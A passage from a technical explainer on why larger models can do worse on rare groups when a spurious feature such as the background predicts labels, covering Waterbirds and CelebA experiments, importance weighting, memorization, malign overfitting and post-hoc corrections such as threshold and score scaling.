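5. The model therefore relies on whichever feature leaves the fewest points to memorize.

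On Waterbirds, the background predicts the wrong label for 5 percent of the training images. If a model would misclassify more than 5 percent of them using the bird alone, it has fewer images to memorize when it relies on the background.

### Fitting every training point

Large networks can fit even wrong labels. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) flipped the labels of 5 percent of the training images in each of two classes, and their network could still separate the classes perfectly.

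But a network that can fit every training point doesn't always do so. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, and a strong L2 penalty kept even the largest models in the 2020 image experiments from reaching zero training error. The argument doesn't apply to models like these. It also gives no reason to expect reliance on the spurious feature when the core feature alone fits every point, because the network then has nothing to memorize.

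### Why loss weights fade

Call a point's score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) its margin $m$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ for a well-classified point. Multiplying that loss by a weight $k$ gives

$$k\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln k)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln k$ from the margin. For a waterbird on land, group reweighting sets $k$ to about 86, and $\ln 86$ is about 4.5.

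Once a linear classifier gets every training point right, scaling up all its parameters by the same factor lowers the loss further without changing any prediction, so training keeps increasing the margins. A shift of 4.5 matters a lot when the margins are around 5, but very little when they are around 500. The classifier's direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which has the largest possible smallest margin for its norm. The max-margin classifier depends only on the training points, not on the loss weights.

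After mathematicians had proved this for linear classifiers, Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images it labelled "dog" followed the weights, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine training runs.

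The weights also lost influence in a BERT model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, though with the most extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading for cats and dogs over 500 epochs. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the effect formally in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent approaches. According to a summary by Stromberg and colleagues, Xu, Ye and Ruan found that weighting common losses leaves the final model unchanged but can speed up convergence on imbalanced data.

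Some training choices preserve the influence of the importance weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of it, probably because the penalty stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, did not restore it. In a ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training, the importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization, and they could only speculate about why.

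This makes the explanation less certain for CelebA than for Waterbirds. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions trained to convergence with almost no regularization, which is close to what the theory describes. The CelebA models were ResNets with batch normalization, trained for only 50 epochs. Reweighting stopped helping the wide ResNets, but Byrd and Lipton's results give little reason to expect that so early in training, in a network with batch normalization.

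### Loss weights when the model can't fit every point

Loss weights keep their influence when no classifier in the model family can fit all the data. Stromberg and colleagues studied this case in 2025 for last-layer retraining, using the model of two Gaussian classes described earlier and a squared-error loss. They calculated how much more weight the rarer class needs for both classes to have the same error. If the rarer class makes up a share $\pi$ of the $n$ examples, the embedding has $d$ coordinates and $\delta = d/n$, their formula simplifies to

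$$\rho = \frac{2(1-\pi)-\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

With plentiful data, $\delta$ is near zero and the required weight $\rho$ is the usual ratio of the class sizes, which is 4 for a class with a 20 percent share. For that class, $\rho$ rises to 7 at $\delta = 0.2$ and grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.4. Above 0.4, no weight can equalize the errors. The weights therefore become less effective well before $\delta$ reaches 1, where the model could fit all the labels exactly.

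In this model, weighting also gives a lower error than discarding examples from the larger class, because weighting still works here and discarding wastes data. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite in large models. With class centres at distance 2 from the origin and $\delta = 0.2$, the formulas give an error of 5.5 percent for the best weight and 9.1 percent for discarding.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by classifying straight hair in CelebA, setting $d$ to 3 because three directions carried nearly all the variance. With 20 retraining images, the adjusted weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual ratio. With 1,000 images, the formula gives almost the usual ratio, but a different weight worked best. They studied class weights rather than group weights, so the result doesn't directly predict worst-group accuracy.

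### The cost of memorizing a point

Sagawa and colleagues use a linear classifier to define memorization exactly. Its input consists of one core number, one spurious number, and $N$ noise coordinates that contain no information about the label.

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right)$$

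The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each +1 or −1. They are equal in the majority groups and opposite in the minority groups. Increasing $N$ makes the model larger.

As $N$ becomes large, each point's noise vector keeps a length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, but the noise vectors of different points become almost perpendicular. The classifier can then fix its error on point $i$ by adding a multiple $\alpha_i$ of that point's noise vector to its parameters. This changes the point's score by about $\alpha_i\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and leaves every other score almost unchanged, so the fix doesn't help on new data.

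The same step adds about $\alpha_i^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. Changing the scores of $k$ points by $t$ each therefore adds about $kt^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which is proportional to the number of points. The norm matters because the max-margin classifier is, up to scale, the smallest-norm classifier that gives every training point a margin of at least 1.

This explanation is less certain for deep networks. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of loss weights fades during training in nonlinear networks, even with the Adam optimizer, which the theory doesn't cover. But that alone doesn't show that training minimizes a norm. The noise vectors are also idealized. Two photographs taken at the same lake share many details, so memorizing one may change the prediction for the other.

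### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 training points, each with two features equal to +1 or −1. The core feature gives the wrong label for 200 points, for example because the bird is partly hidden. The spurious feature gives the wrong label for 50. Each point also has its own noise vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others.

Consider a classifier that uses only one feature, with weight $u$, and let $k$ be the number of the $n$ points for which that feature is wrong. A point that the feature gets right needs a further $1-u$ from its noise vector to reach a margin of 1. A point that the feature gets wrong needs $1+u$. The squared norm is

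$$u^2 + (n-k)(1-u)^2 + k(1+u)^2$$

and its smallest possible value is $n-(n-2k)^2/(n+1)$. The table gives this value for each feature, first with 50 errors for the spurious feature and then with 300. The last two rows show the weights in the smallest-norm solution when the classifier can use both features and their errors are independent.

| | Spurious feature wrong for 50 | Spurious feature wrong for 300 |
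|---|---|---|
| Squared norm, core feature only | 640 | 640 |
| Squared norm, spurious feature only | 191 | 840 |
| Core weight when both are available | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Spurious weight when both are available | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The memorized noise vectors do not help classify a new point, so the feature with the larger weight determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree. In the first case, the classifier always follows the spurious feature and misclassifies every new point where that feature is wrong, while in the second it always follows the core feature. Multiplying the loss on the 50 exceptions by any positive number would not change either solution.

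The preference for the spurious feature depends on the core feature being wrong for more points. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true. On Waterbirds, if a classifier could recognize the bird in more than 95 percent of the training images from the model's representation, the model would favour the bird by this count. The prediction therefore depends on the quality of the features that the model starts with.

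They suggest that a model might also use the spurious feature because a classifier based on the core feature, though accurate, could be complicated and so need a large norm even if it had few points to memorize.

### The simulations

Sagawa and colleagues tested the argument on 3,000 artificial points with 200 input dimensions, 100 for the core feature and 100 for the spurious one. Each core coordinate is the label plus noise with variance 100, and each spurious coordinate is the spurious attribute plus noise with variance 1. The majority groups contain 90 percent of the points. They used the same reweighted logistic regression on random features as in the Waterbirds experiment.

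They call the ratio of the two variances the spurious-core information ratio (SCR):

$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

In this example, the spurious coordinates are much more informative about their attribute than the core coordinates are about the label. Averaging the 100 core coordinates reduces the noise variance from 100 to 1, but the sign of the average is still wrong for 16 percent of points, or about 480 of the 3,000. The average of the spurious coordinates almost always gives the right attribute, so predicting the label from it is wrong only for the 300 minority points. A large model should therefore use the spurious feature, because it then has fewer points to memorize.

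The lowest worst-group test error was 28.5 percent, from a model too small to fit every training point. For very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55 percent, even though their average error was lower than that of the small models. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups, despite zero training error on both. With the spurious signal replaced by noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so size alone didn't cause the harm. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 48 percent at every size, as in the image experiments.

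Changing the data could reverse the effect. With groups of equal size (a majority share of 0.5), large models had a lower worst-group error than every small model. A model that relied on the spurious feature would then have to memorize 1,500 points, compared with about 480 for a model that relied on the core feature.

Adding noise to the spurious coordinates, while leaving the core coordinates unchanged, lowered the SCR. Small models did better than large ones only when the SCR was at least 1. Counting each feature's errors separately would put the reversal at an SCR of about 2, so this simple count gets the direction of the effect right but the reversal point only roughly. Raising the SCR harmed only the large models, while raising the majority share harmed models of every size.

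The argument also helps explain why discarding majority examples worked better than reweighting in the image experiments. Unlike reweighting, discarding reduces the number of points that a network relying on the core feature must memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4 percent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent. This was more than 10 points lower than that of the best small reweighted network, and the average error was almost the same.

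This supports the idea that the number of exceptions matters, but it doesn't show that memorization is the reason. In balanced data, the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label, so a model that had relied on it because it was simple would also be less likely to use it.

### The theorem for linear classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of the argument for the linear classifier with noise coordinates. Let $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ be the numbers of majority and minority points, and $p_{\text{maj}}$ the majority share. The theorem assumes that

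$$p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1-\tfrac{1}{2001}, \quad n_{\text{min}} \ge 100, \quad \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1, \quad \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le \frac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}, \quad \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$$

Under these conditions, there is an $N_0$ such that, for every $N > N_0$, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The result applies to both ordinary and reweighted training, since both lead to the max-margin classifier when the data are separable.

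For comparison, by the same theorem, a reweighted model with no noise coordinates has worst-group error below 1/4 when $p_{\text{maj}} = 1-1/2001$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0$ and both group sizes grow without limit.

These conditions are much more extreme than those in the experiments. The majority share must be at least 99.95 percent, compared with 90 percent in the simulations and 95 percent on Waterbirds. The theorem also requires at least 100 minority points, so there must be at least 200,000 majority points. It compares only the two ends of the size range, so it doesn't imply that the error rises steadily in between.

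The proof for large models works as follows.

1. Construct a classifier that gives the core feature zero weight, uses the spurious feature for the majority points and memorizes every minority point. Its squared norm is at most a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\text{min}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.
2. The max-margin solution has the smallest norm of all classifiers that give every point a margin of at least 1, so its norm can't be larger than this. Since each memorized point adds to the norm, the solution can memorize only about half a percent of the majority points.
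3. Write $w_c$ and $w_s$ for its weights on the core and spurious features, and $S=\sqrt{w_c^2\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+w_s^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$ for the resulting noise in the score. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $q$ the share of majority points that the classifier memorizes. Apart from small error terms,

$$\text{worst-group error} \ge \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_s-w_c}{S}\right), \qquad q \ge \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1-w_s-w_c}{S}\right)$$

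4. Raising $w_s$ increases the first bound and lowers the second. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both and adding the results removes $w_s$, and the sum is at least $-2w_c/S$, which can't be lower than −2 when $\sigma_{\text{core}}\ge 1$.
5. With $q$ at about half a percent, its term in the sum is about −2.5. The term for the worst-group error must then be at least 0.5, which corresponds to an error of about 69 percent. The small error terms reduce the guarantee to 2/3.

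A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would have to memorize a fixed fraction of all $n$ points. Its squared norm would therefore grow with $n$ rather than $n_{\text{min}}$, and would exceed that of the constructed classifier when minority points are rare enough.

### Any classifier that fits all the data

The 2020 theorem covers only the max-margin classifier. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings no training method can fit every point and avoid the problem. The paper considers two training environments, such as two hospitals, in which the same core signal predicts the label but the spurious signal differs in strength. A classifier's robust error is its highest error as the spurious signal varies from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other.

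For any two sample sizes above 65, they show that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three things hold, each with at least 99 percent probability:

- A simple classifier can fit all the training data with a clear margin.
- Any method whose classifier separates the training data by a chosen margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50 percent.
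- A two-stage method that doesn't have to fit all the data can get the robust error below any chosen target.

A classifier that uses only the core signal would also fit all the training data in this setting. It is hard to find because, in so many dimensions, the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from other classifiers that fit equally well.

The theorem guarantees only that such settings exist, and the spurious signal in them is often much stronger than the core signal. The two can be similarly strong when one environment is very small, but it must then have less than one example for every 4,600 in the other. Like the 2020 theorem, this version needs extreme imbalance. The proof also covers only linear classifiers.

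The two-stage method of Wald and colleagues trains a separate classifier on half the data from each of two environments, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers. Since the second stage sets only two numbers, it can't memorize the data. Last-layer retraining likewise uses held-out data to set the last layer's weights.

Wald and colleagues tested a related method on Waterbirds with random features from a fixed ResNet-18. A penalty on the difference in missed waterbirds between land and water backgrounds reduced that difference in small models, but stopped working at about 1,000 random features, where the models began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20 percent at every size. They did not report worst-group accuracy.

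### Very wide models under ordinary training

Bombari and Mondelli show that a very wide model can rely on a spurious feature even without reweighting or noisier core features. They analyse ordinary regression with a squared-error loss, where the input has $d$ core numbers and $d$ spurious numbers and the label depends only on the core numbers. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace an example's core numbers with those of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

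$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{spu}}),\, y\big)$$

If the model ignores the spurious part, $C$ is zero. For linear regression with more examples than inputs and no penalty, $C$ is zero on average. An L2 penalty makes $C$ positive by shifting some of the weight from the core numbers to the spurious numbers correlated with them. A very strong penalty brings $C$ back towards zero by shrinking the whole output.

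Their result for large models concerns random features. When the number of random features $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with an L2 penalty of strength

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty used in training, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the first term is positive, so the wide model behaves as if it had a penalty and can rely on the spurious feature. In their simulation with $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this built-in penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and $C$ was clearly positive. For an almost linear activation it was about 0.005, and $C$ was close to zero. Both models were very wide, so the number of parameters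 alone didn't determine how far they relied on the spurious feature.

An L2 penalty can therefore have opposite effects in different settings. A strong penalty lowered worst-group error in the reweighted image experiments by preventing memorization, but a moderate penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature in ordinary regression. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution loss lies in the range where a stronger penalty increases $C$, so choosing the penalty by average performance leaves some reliance on the spurious feature.

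Models have been found to rely more on spurious features that are simple, meaning that most of their variance lies in a few directions. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the variance of the backgrounds more evenly across directions reduced $C$. A model might therefore favour the background because it is simple, as well as because it has low noise.

The theorem assumes an activation function with odd symmetry, which excludes the ReLU used in the 2020 Waterbirds experiment. Bombari and Mondelli expect the result to hold more broadly. The theorem also doesn't predict that reliance keeps growing with width. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula doesn't depend on $p$, and with a fixed positive $\lambda$, adding random features weakens the effective penalty.

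## Whether the harm lies in the features or in the final layer

A wide network that misclassifies blond men may encode hair colour badly, or it may encode it well but give it too little weight in the prediction. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, asked which explains overparameterized networks' errors on rare groups. They trained networks in the ordinary way and then corrected them without changing the features, which can work only if the features already contain the information needed to classify rare groups correctly.

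They first plotted the networks' representations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together. Each group formed a reasonably clear cluster, which suggests that the representations distinguished the groups. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot can't show how accurately a linear layer would separate the classes, which the two corrections test more directly.

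### Two corrections for a trained network

One correction refits the classification layer on frozen embeddings, for example after discarding part of the dominant groups. Kirichenko and colleagues developed the same idea into DFR a year later. The choice of images for the refit matters when the network has zero training error. The network's embeddings of the 56 training waterbirds on land may reflect details it memorized about those images, and a new layer that relies on such details would do well on the 56 images but badly on new ones. Refitting on held-out images avoids this problem.

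The other correction, threshold correction, leaves the final layer unchanged as well. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for "waterbird" and $a(x)$ the background.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, so that it predicts "waterbird" when $f(x) > 0$.
2. Compute the scores of a validation set with known groups.
3. Use these scores to choose one threshold for water backgrounds and another for land.
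4. Predict "waterbird" for a new image when $f(x) > t_{a(x)}$, where $t_{a(x)}$ is the threshold for its background.

Menon and colleagues chose this form because the scores of different groups differed by a consistent shift. In the two-feature example, the score after one training step was $0.25c + 0.90s$, and the classifier misclassified both minority groups. A threshold of +0.90 for water and −0.90 for land cancels the background's contribution and makes every prediction correct. No single threshold could do this, because a landbird on water scores higher (+0.65) than a waterbird on land (−0.65).

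Real scores on Waterbirds behave similarly. Each score is roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. If it were exactly that sum, using a separate threshold for each background would remove the background's whole effect.

Threshold correction is harder to pass than refitting because it uses one number per image, while refitting uses the whole embedding. If threshold correction works, the original final layer already responds consistently to the bird, but the background outweighs it. If only refitting works, the embedding contains information about the bird that the original layer uses poorly. If both fail, the network may not have learned the bird's features, or may encode them in a form that a linear layer can't use.

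Menon and colleagues report that, on CelebA and Waterbirds, correcting a network after training was competitive with methods that change the training itself. They conclude that ordinary training produces reasonable representations and scores. They also found that increasing model complexity can improve worst-group error when the network is corrected.

The published claim is only that the bias can be confined to the classification layer in "certain settings". A differently worded abstract under Menon's name on Google's research site goes further and describes the bias as "easily corrected". The published wording fits the evidence better, since success on two datasets doesn't rule out that some networks learn poor features.

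### How a correction can reverse the effect of size

A larger model can have a higher worst-group error than a small one before correction and a lower one afterwards. Suppose the score is

$$f = \mu c + b s + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $s$ are +1 or −1 for the bird and the background, as before, and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Here $\mu$ measures how clearly the score separates the birds and $b$ how strongly it follows the background. With a threshold of zero, the error rate is $Q(\mu+b)$ in the majority groups and $Q(\mu-b)$ in the minority groups, where $Q$ is the normal tail probability used earlier. With a threshold of $b$ for water and $-b$ for land, it is $Q(\mu)$ in every group.

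Take an invented small model with $\mu = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, and an invented large one with $\mu = 2$ and $b = 1.5$. The large model separates the birds better but also follows the background more. If the majority groups make up 95 percent of the data, the errors are:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, threshold zero | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Worst-group error, threshold zero | 15.9% | 30.9% |
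| Error in every group, one threshold per background | 6.7% | 2.3% |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the 2020 experiments with group reweighting, and the last row shows the pattern that Menon and colleagues describe. The two findings are compatible because worst-group error depends on the difference between $\mu$ and $b$ before correction, but on $\mu$ alone after it. The correction also raises the average error of both models, because the background helps to classify 95 percent of the images.

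### The frozen features in the Waterbirds experiment

In their 2020 Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues froze the ResNet-18 and trained only a linear layer on random features of its output. Because the ResNet-18 never trained on Waterbirds, neither the spurious correlation nor model size could have damaged its features. The whole rise in worst-group error with model size therefore came from how the linear layer was trained.

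The largest models could also have done better with the features they had. Any 90 of the 10,000 random features in the largest model come from the same distribution as the 90 features of the best small model. A final layer that used only those 90 and gave the rest a weight of zero should therefore have a worst-group error of about 27 percent, but reweighted training led to a worse layer.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a larger linear classifier can use fixed features less well, but not that larger networks learn worse features. A practitioner who trains a linear layer on a long, frozen embedding could have the same problem.

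### Discarding majority examples

In the same 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues used a correction of this kind, called subsampling. They randomly reduced every other group to the size of the smallest, then trained on the plain average loss. This leaves 56 images per group on Waterbirds (224 of the 4,795) and 1,387 per group on CelebA (5,548 of the 162,770).

Subsampling reversed the effect of size, so that larger models had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error on both datasets. The large subsampled models, trained on less than 5 percent of the data, did about as well as the best small reweighted models trained on all of it, and on CelebA they did better on the worst group. The large subsampled models were also much less sensitive to the strength of the L2 penalty than large reweighted models.

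On Waterbirds, the 2020 study in effect did the refitting that Menon and colleagues later proposed. It kept the features frozen and trained only the final layer on balanced data, so the gain must come from that layer. The study found that, for a linear classifier on fixed features, a larger model can do better on the worst group when the final layer is trained on balanced groups.

Subsampling increased average error, however. On CelebA, the large subsampled network had an average error of 11.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the best network with ordinary training on all the data. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension in which a large model and the full dataset both reduce average error, but a low worst-group error seemed to require giving up one of them.

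The comparison shows that a large model isn't harmful in itself, and that group imbalance contributes to the harm under reweighting. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of imbalance, because subsampling also shrinks the dataset and, on CelebA, the training schedule changed too. The subsampled CelebA networks trained for 500 epochs instead of 50, but their epochs were so much shorter that they received only about a third as many weight updates (roughly 22,000 compared with 64,000). A control with the original imbalance, but the same number of images and training schedule as the subsampled runs, would separate the effect of imbalance from the others.

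The advantage of subsampling over reweighting also depends on the networks. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity and colleagues cite earlier findings that subsampling gives large models state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy. A later comparison is less favourable. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNets with both methods:

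| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, group reweighting | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, subsampling | 87.8% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds, group reweighting | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, subsampling | 86.5% | 87.3% |

The differences in worst-group accuracy are smaller than the spread between runs, but on Waterbirds subsampling lowered average accuracy by almost eight points. Reweighting may have worked here because Seo and Han tuned the learning rate and the L2 penalty for each method, trying penalties as strong as 1.0. The 2020 networks for which reweighting failed were trained with a weak penalty and fitted all the training data.

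### Scaling the class scores

The main purpose of Seo and Han's paper was to test an even simpler correction. They multiply each class's score by a constant and predict the class with the largest product:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_c \; s_c\,\hat{y}_c(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $s_c$ is that class's factor. They try factors from about 1/17,000 to 17,000 on a validation set with group labels, keep the ones that give the best result on the chosen measure, and apply them to the test set. With two classes and scores that are probabilities, applying the factors is the same as moving a single threshold for all images.

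Two refinements let the factors vary between images. One sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by their features, finds factors for each cluster, and gives every test image the factors of its cluster. The other resembles threshold correction. It finds factors for each value of the spurious feature and trains a separate model to estimate that value for test images. The table includes group DRO for comparison.

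| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA (ResNet-18) | Waterbirds (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.5 ± 6.1 | 76.3 ± 0.8 |
| With one factor per class | 82.8 ± 3.3 | 81.6 ± 1.9 |
| With factors per cluster | 87.2 ± 2.0 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |
| With factors per estimated spurious value | 88.5 ± 1.8 | 89.3 ± 0.4 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 88.0 ± 1.0 |

The first four rows describe the same trained networks, and only the decision rule changes. On CelebA, one factor per class raised even the worst group's accuracy to about 83 percent. Most of the original shortfall therefore seems to come from predicting "blond", the rarer class, too rarely overall, and less of it from treating men and women differently. On Waterbirds, one factor per class helped much less than separate factors. This fits the two-feature example, where the two backgrounds shift the score in opposite directions and no single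 threshold can correct both shifts.

The main results tables are easy to misread because Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each measure. For CelebA with one factor per class, the tables list 82.8 percent worst-group accuracy and 95.8 percent average accuracy, but no single classifier achieves both. Choosing the factors for worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy from 95.5 to 92.2 percent, while choosing them for average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of only 45.0 percent.

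The correction does little on some other datasets. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images from several world regions, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.7 percent with one factor per class and to 36.2 percent with clusters. FMoW's test images come from later years than its training images, so a shifted threshold is probably not the main problem. On FairFace, a set of face photographs with nine classes, worst-group accuracy rose only from 15.8 to 19.2 percent. By comparison, the correction gained 11 points on the toxic comments of CivilComments.

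Seo and Han acknowledge that rescaling scores doesn't remove the spurious feature from the representation, and that many training methods for robustness may also leave it there and adjust the predictions instead. Results on CelebA from two such methods, which train without group labels, support this. Before scaling, their worst-group accuracy was 55.6 and 75.1 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for ordinary training. Scaling each class's score by a single factor raised their accuracy to 78.7 and 82.9 percent, no better than ordinary training with the same correction. Seo and Han's main results use one network per dataset. They also tested a ResNet-50 on CelebA but did not study how size affects the corrected accuracy.

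### What the CelebA width experiment leaves open

The frozen-feature argument doesn't apply to the 2020 CelebA experiment because Sagawa and colleagues trained the whole ResNet-10. Either the features or the final layer could have caused the rise in worst-group error there.

The subsampling result shows that a wide ResNet-10 can learn features good enough for a worst-group error of 15.1 percent when it trains on balanced data. But the reweighted network trained on the full dataset and may have learned worse features, so the result doesn't establish whether the harm lies in the features or in the final layer.

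Seo and Han's CelebA result makes the final layer a more likely cause. They also trained a whole network on CelebA, and changing only its decision rule reduced worst-group error from 65.5 to 11.5 percent. Unlike the wide ResNet-10s, however, their network trained without reweighting, and it started from ImageNet weights, while the ResNet-10s seem to have started from random weights. Starting weights can matter a lot. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, a new final layer raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9 percent. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, so networks trained on it from random weights have a better chance of learning useful features, but whether these ResNet-10s did is a guess.

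Refitting the final layer of each 2020 network on the same balanced, held-out images would show whether the harm lies in the features or in the final layer. If the wide networks then had the lowest worst-group error, their features would be sound. The test would need care because wider networks have larger embeddings, so the refitted layers would differ greatly in size. If the last stage keeps its usual proportion to the first, the embedding has 8 numbers at width 1 and 768 at width 96.

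### The need for group labels

Both of Menon and colleagues' corrections need group labels. Without correction, the ResNet-18 in the CelebA comparison gets about two thirds of its worst group wrong, however well its features encode hair colour. Base WGA is therefore the right measure for a network that will be deployed as trained.

The small 2020 models did well only with group reweighting, which requires labels. Anyone with those labels could also correct a large model, so the need for labels is not a reason to choose a smaller network. Without labels, a smaller network did not help.

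The methods differ in which labels they need and when:

| Method | Group labels needed in advance | Needed for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting or subsampling | All training examples | Nothing |
| Refitting the final layer | The examples used for the refit | Nothing |
| One threshold per background | Validation set | The background, known or estimated |
| Factors per class or per cluster | Validation set | Nothing |

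Threshold correction has the most awkward requirement, because it involves knowing or estimating the spurious feature of every image the network classifies. Seo and Han found that estimating it takes few labels. With gender labels for 0.1 percent of the CelebA training images, about 160 photographs, their estimator identified gender correctly in 92.6 percent of test images, and worst-group accuracy after scaling was 88.4 percent. They still used a labelled validation set to choose the scaling factors.

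The validation set can also be small, though the results are less reliable. With 1 percent of CelebA's validation images, using one factor per class gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three runs. Using separate factors for each cluster gave only 60.4 percent, because each of the 20 clusters had very few images for choosing the factors.

Other methods infer the groups. *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (2025) describes one for models that link images and text. The method first removes class information from the image features and trains a deliberately biased classifier on what remains. This classifier's mistakes help identify minority examples, and a further step corrects for the sizes of the inferred groups. The method needs no group labels for training and tunes less than 0.01 percent of the model's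 parameters.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) report that earlier work found many methods for correcting a model's last layer susceptible to label noise, meaning errors in the labels. They propose an addition to last-layer retraining that compensates for this noise.

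## Larger pretrained models under ordinary training

Someone without group labels can still choose which pretrained network to fine-tune. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 adds parameters and changes the features from which fine-tuning starts. Both networks learned from the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, but the larger one learned to classify them better. Pretrained scale means model size varied in this way, by fine-tuning larger members of a pretrained family. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) instead varied width at fixed data, which means adding units or random features while keeping the training set and any pretrained model the same.

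If a larger pretrained network makes fewer errors on minority groups, the cause could be its capacity or its better starting features. Training every size from both pretrained and random weights helps to separate the two, because if a wider network that starts from random weights makes more errors on these groups, the extra capacity is the likely cause.

### Pretrained and from-scratch series

Pham and colleagues did this in 2021, using ordinary training on four tasks: Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour, CelebA lipstick (with earrings as the spurious feature) and MultiNLI.

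| Network | What varies | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Depth, from 18 to 152 layers | Pretrained and random |
| ResNet-18 | Width, from a quarter of the standard width to the full width | Pretrained and random |
| VGG (convolutional, without residual connections) | Depth | Pretrained |
| MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network for phones) | Width | Pretrained |
| BERT | Depth and width | Pretrained and random |

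They trained most of the image networks for 100 epochs, until training accuracy was close to 100 percent, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs. To check that the trends were stable, they reshuffled the examples among the training, validation and test sets, keeping each set's group proportions, and trained again.

For pretrained networks, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but hardly changed on the two CelebA tasks. For randomly initialized networks, size made little difference on any task, and they did worse than pretrained networks of the same architecture.

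The larger from-scratch networks had the same added capacity but no better starting features, so the improvement on Waterbirds and MultiNLI probably depends on pretraining. However, networks that start from random weights may perform too poorly on Waterbirds for size to matter. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ResNets with 50 to 152 layers from random weights and measured a WGA of only 32.2 percent with ordinary training. Pham and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.01 for the random ResNets and 0.0005 for the pretrained ones of varying depth, so the starting weights weren't the only difference.

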